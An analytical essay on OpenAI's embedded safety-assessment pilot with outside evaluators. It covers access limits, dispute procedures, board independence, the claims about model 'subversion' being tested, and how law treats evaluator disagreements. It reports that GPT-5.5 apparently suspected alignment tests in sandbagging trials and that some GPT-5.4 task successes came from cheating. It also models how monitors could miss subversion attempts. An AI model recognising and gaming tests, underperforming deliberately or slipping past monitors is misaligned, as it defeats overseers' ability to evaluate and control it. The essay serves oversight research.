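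### Facts learned from employees

Apollo agreed not to publish what OpenAI's employees tell it on their word alone. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo can look for the logs, and if they independently establish the fact, the rule no longer prevents publication. Otherwise, Apollo needs a formal attestation, meaning that OpenAI officially confirms the information. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

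A rule like this is reasonable because engineers can misremember or know only some of the facts, and a company is easier to hold to a formal statement than to an informal remark. But OpenAI might decline to attest to a claim because it is false, because nobody can confirm it, or because it is embarrassing, and readers who learn only that OpenAI declined can't tell which. Apollo's reports would be much more useful if they gave the subject of each refused attestation and OpenAI's reason, as far as confidentiality allows.

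Apollo's access to employees is also limited. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI approves certain employees in advance, and that assessors have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to talk to people who haven't been approved in advance.

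This rule will probably discourage the people with the most to say. An employee who thinks a manager has played down a risk would have to tell the company about the conversation before it properly began. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that staff may tell on-site reviewers about concerns they haven't raised with management, and lists this among the confidentiality risks for developers. But such disclosures benefit the safety case, as BlackBerry QNX found when it asked its programmers an open question.

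The signatories of the open letter want "candid and direct one-on-one communication with relevant staff". A workable compromise would be to let any employee talk to the assessors in confidence but keep the attestation rule for publication. OpenAI would still have some control over which of its employees' remarks became public, but not over which ones the assessors heard.

### From OpenAI's contact to the board

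Transluce and OpenAI have agreed on a route for disagreements about access, redactions and other conditions of the work:

1. Transluce raises the matter with its point of contact at OpenAI.
2. It can then escalate to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company.
3. If that isn't enough, it can raise concerns with the committee directly.

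The direct route is valuable because executives can't filter what the committee hears. The committee also receives the complete findings, so it can see what OpenAI removed from the public version.

This procedure covers disputes about the conditions of the assessment, not its findings. If Transluce concludes that one of OpenAI's tests misses deception and OpenAI's researchers disagree, nobody has to decide who is right. Transluce can publish its view, at least for released models, but its terms give it no power to delay a training run or a release. By contrast, OpenAI's training team has to respond to an internal dissent report before senior leaders decide whether a run goes ahead. An outside assessor's objection would carry more weight if it went through the same process.

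Transluce's published terms also set no deadline for the committee and don't require it to give reasons. The pilot lasts only six weeks, so a dispute about access that took a month to settle would be nearly as bad as a refusal. Transluce can publish which requests OpenAI declined, but if OpenAI is just slow to answer, there may be no refusal to report.

Transluce describes the committee as independent. The *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy site critical of the company, argues that the Foundation's full board is not independent enough. Nine of the board's 11 members also sit on the board of the for-profit company. The other two are Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety and joined on 9 September 2026. OpenAI had promised California's attorney general to add a director who served only the nonprofit, and his appointment came about six weeks before the deadline.

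The overlap matters in a dispute over redaction, where the public's interest in a finding may conflict with the company's interest in keeping it private. Someone who sits on both boards has duties on both sides. The figure of two in 11 covers the full board, but what matters for Transluce is who sits on the committee. Kolter chaired it when OpenAI restructured in 2025, so its leadership was then more independent than the full board's figure suggests.

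### Does this amount to employee-level access?

OpenAI's announcement includes protocols for resolving disputes, attesting to what employees say, disclosing conflicts of interest and timing publication. The company says it gives assessors access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, described this as deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI told NPR that it was starting small partly because no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet. It expects the relationships to deepen, and OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

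There is also a security argument for restrictions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* explains that assessors inside a company may overhear conversations or see systems unrelated to their work, and may later join a competitor. It recommends limiting their access to what the relevant employees have, and restricting how soon they can join a competitor. On this view, some limits are compatible with Altman's promise, since most employees can't open every file either.

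The critics reply that OpenAI's limits are far tighter than that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of them can read the company's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work. Tomek Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, and was one of three safety employees the company later fired.

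Korbak and Von Arx are right about the main point, because the assessors agree with them. Transluce writes that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had said the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Alex Meinke, who leads research at Apollo, thinks OpenAI understood the job to cover only "one part of one model's training". Mowshowitz takes a reasonable middle position, welcoming the programme as voluntary but insisting that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

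Narrow access affects how readers should interpret an assessor's silence. If Apollo's report contains no objection to the way OpenAI monitors its agents, Apollo may have examined the monitoring and found it sound, or it may never have seen the relevant part. Apollo has promised to list the questions it couldn't assess, which should prevent this confusion if the list is specific enough.

The four assessors also have different jobs. METR is studying one training run, Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, and Apollo is investigating whether models work against their developer. Goodfire will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for those researchers, though it will also publish some of what it learns, and Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

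This division of labour lets the assessors examine more, but it gives them few chances to disagree with each other. The signatories of the open letter want companies to embed several organisations and to encourage them to share how their conclusions differ from one another's and from employees'. That requires at least two assessors to examine the same claim. OpenAI could arrange this with little effort by having Apollo and METR both judge one claim about the large training run before either sees the other's answer.

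### Testing the developer's own claims

An assessor with a broad brief can produce a long report that doesn't clearly support or contradict any of the developer's claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (30 September 2026) proposes building each assessment around the developer's safety claims, which the evaluators would try to verify or falsify. This makes disagreements much easier to record, because each finding addresses a specific claim.

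OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) makes a related recommendation that evaluation reports state which claim a test was designed to examine and what evidence shows that the result is valid. One of its examples is METR's test of how long a task GPT-5.4 could complete. The first estimate was about 13 hours, but it fell to about 6 when METR's reviewers found that some of the successes came from cheating and stopped counting them. Citing either number without the claim it supports could start a pointless argument.

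OpenAI's playbook mainly concerns what models can do and how well safeguards hold up. It explicitly leaves open how outsiders should evaluate claims about misalignment, which are the ones Apollo wants to test. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence if it is to continue safely. They all concern "subversion", in which a model undermines the methods its developer uses to align or control it or its successors. OpenAI's announcement lists four similar claims for the pilot, with some differences in wording:

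| Apollo's proposal, October | OpenAI's announcement, November |
|---|---|
| Training did not incentivise subversion | Training did not incentivise subversion |
| Strong tests suggest that the model has no propensity for subversion | Strong tests do not elicit subversion |
| The model never attempted subversion during internal deployment | Models have not attempted subversion during internal use |
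| Subversive reasoning would be detected | The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable |

The first and third claims are practically the same in both versions, but OpenAI's versions of the second and fourth are weaker. A test can fail to elicit subversion because the model has no tendency towards it or because the model recognises the test. OpenAI reports that Apollo ran into this problem with GPT-5.5. Apollo let the model believe that a high score might lead to unlearning or block its deployment, and the model still answered correctly. But in 52% of these trials its written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test, while none did in the comparison versions. The correct answers are therefore good evidence that the test did not elicit deliberate underperformance, but weaker evidence that the model has no tendency to underperform.

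Reasoning can be detectable even if nobody detects it. A model might write its plan in plain English in a log that no monitor reads. Apollo's own announcement of the pilot also used the word "detectable", so Apollo seems to have accepted this weaker claim, at least for now. The final reports should quote the exact claim Apollo tested, or readers may credit OpenAI with the stronger claim that the reasoning is detected.

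The third claim also depends heavily on the fourth. One confirmed attempt is enough to falsify the claim that models have never attempted subversion, but a clean record verifies it only if the monitors would have noticed an attempt. Suppose that a model made *k* attempts and that monitoring had an independent chance *d* of catching each one. The probability that the record would still look clean is:

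(1 − *d*)ᵏ

If monitoring has a 20% chance of catching each of five attempts, the chance that it misses all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With a 90% chance of catching each, it is 1 in 100,000. If Apollo found no attempts in OpenAI's records but couldn't establish how good the monitoring was, it would have little basis for verifying the third claim. In a safety case, this uncertainty about the monitoring would be an undercutting defeater.

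An assessment of this kind can therefore find a claim verified, falsified or undecided. Researchers at Nightingale think the limits on access could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive result, according to EconoTimes. An undecided result would still be useful if Apollo explained whether nobody yet knows how to test the claim, which calls for research, or OpenAI refused to provide the data, which calls for a decision by OpenAI. If the developer has the burden of proof, it shouldn't be able to rely on a claim that stayed undecided because it refused to provide data.

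### What the law requires

A contract binds only the companies that sign it, and they can ask for different terms next time. Legislation could set a minimum for everyone, but the main rules on frontier AI deal more with whether outsiders take part than with what happens when they disagree.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer could comply by reporting that an evaluator took part, without mentioning that the evaluator rejected the developer's conclusion.

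Under the same law, developers have to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* quotes the required schedule as every three months or another reasonable interval, and suggests that embedded assessments could supply evidence for these reports. The summaries would be a natural place to record open objections, particularly objections about internal models that an evaluator can't publish. At present the developer decides how to summarise any disagreement.

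The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is voluntary, and companies sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or a reasonable search finds no suitable evaluator. They also have to give the EU's AI Office any available reports from those evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows. The regulator can then read an objection in the evaluator's own words, but the code doesn't require the company to list its disagreements with the evaluator or respond to them.

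A small addition to either set of rules would fill this gap. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes letting developers check findings for factual accuracy, publish a response to unresolved disagreements, and later report how they will address concerning findings. It presents these mainly as ways for developers to protect their reputations. If a regulator made the response compulsory, readers would see both sides of each dispute, which they could not do in METR's reviews of Anthropic. Developers could hardly object that this was unfair, and it would cost much less than the assessment.

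Courts can also decide who reads a disagreement, whatever the parties agreed. A federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach there. An AI evaluator's notes could become evidence in the same way, depending on the law and the evaluator's role. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that evaluators promise to tell the developer about any legal demand for such material, where the law allows, and ask the court to keep sensitive material confidential.

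The prospect of a lawsuit gives companies a reason to prefer that reviewers raise serious objections by telephone, and everyone else a reason to want those objections in writing. The signatories of the open letter ask for protection from retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues even when an evaluator's findings are unflattering. Both would make it easier for evaluators to insist on a written record.
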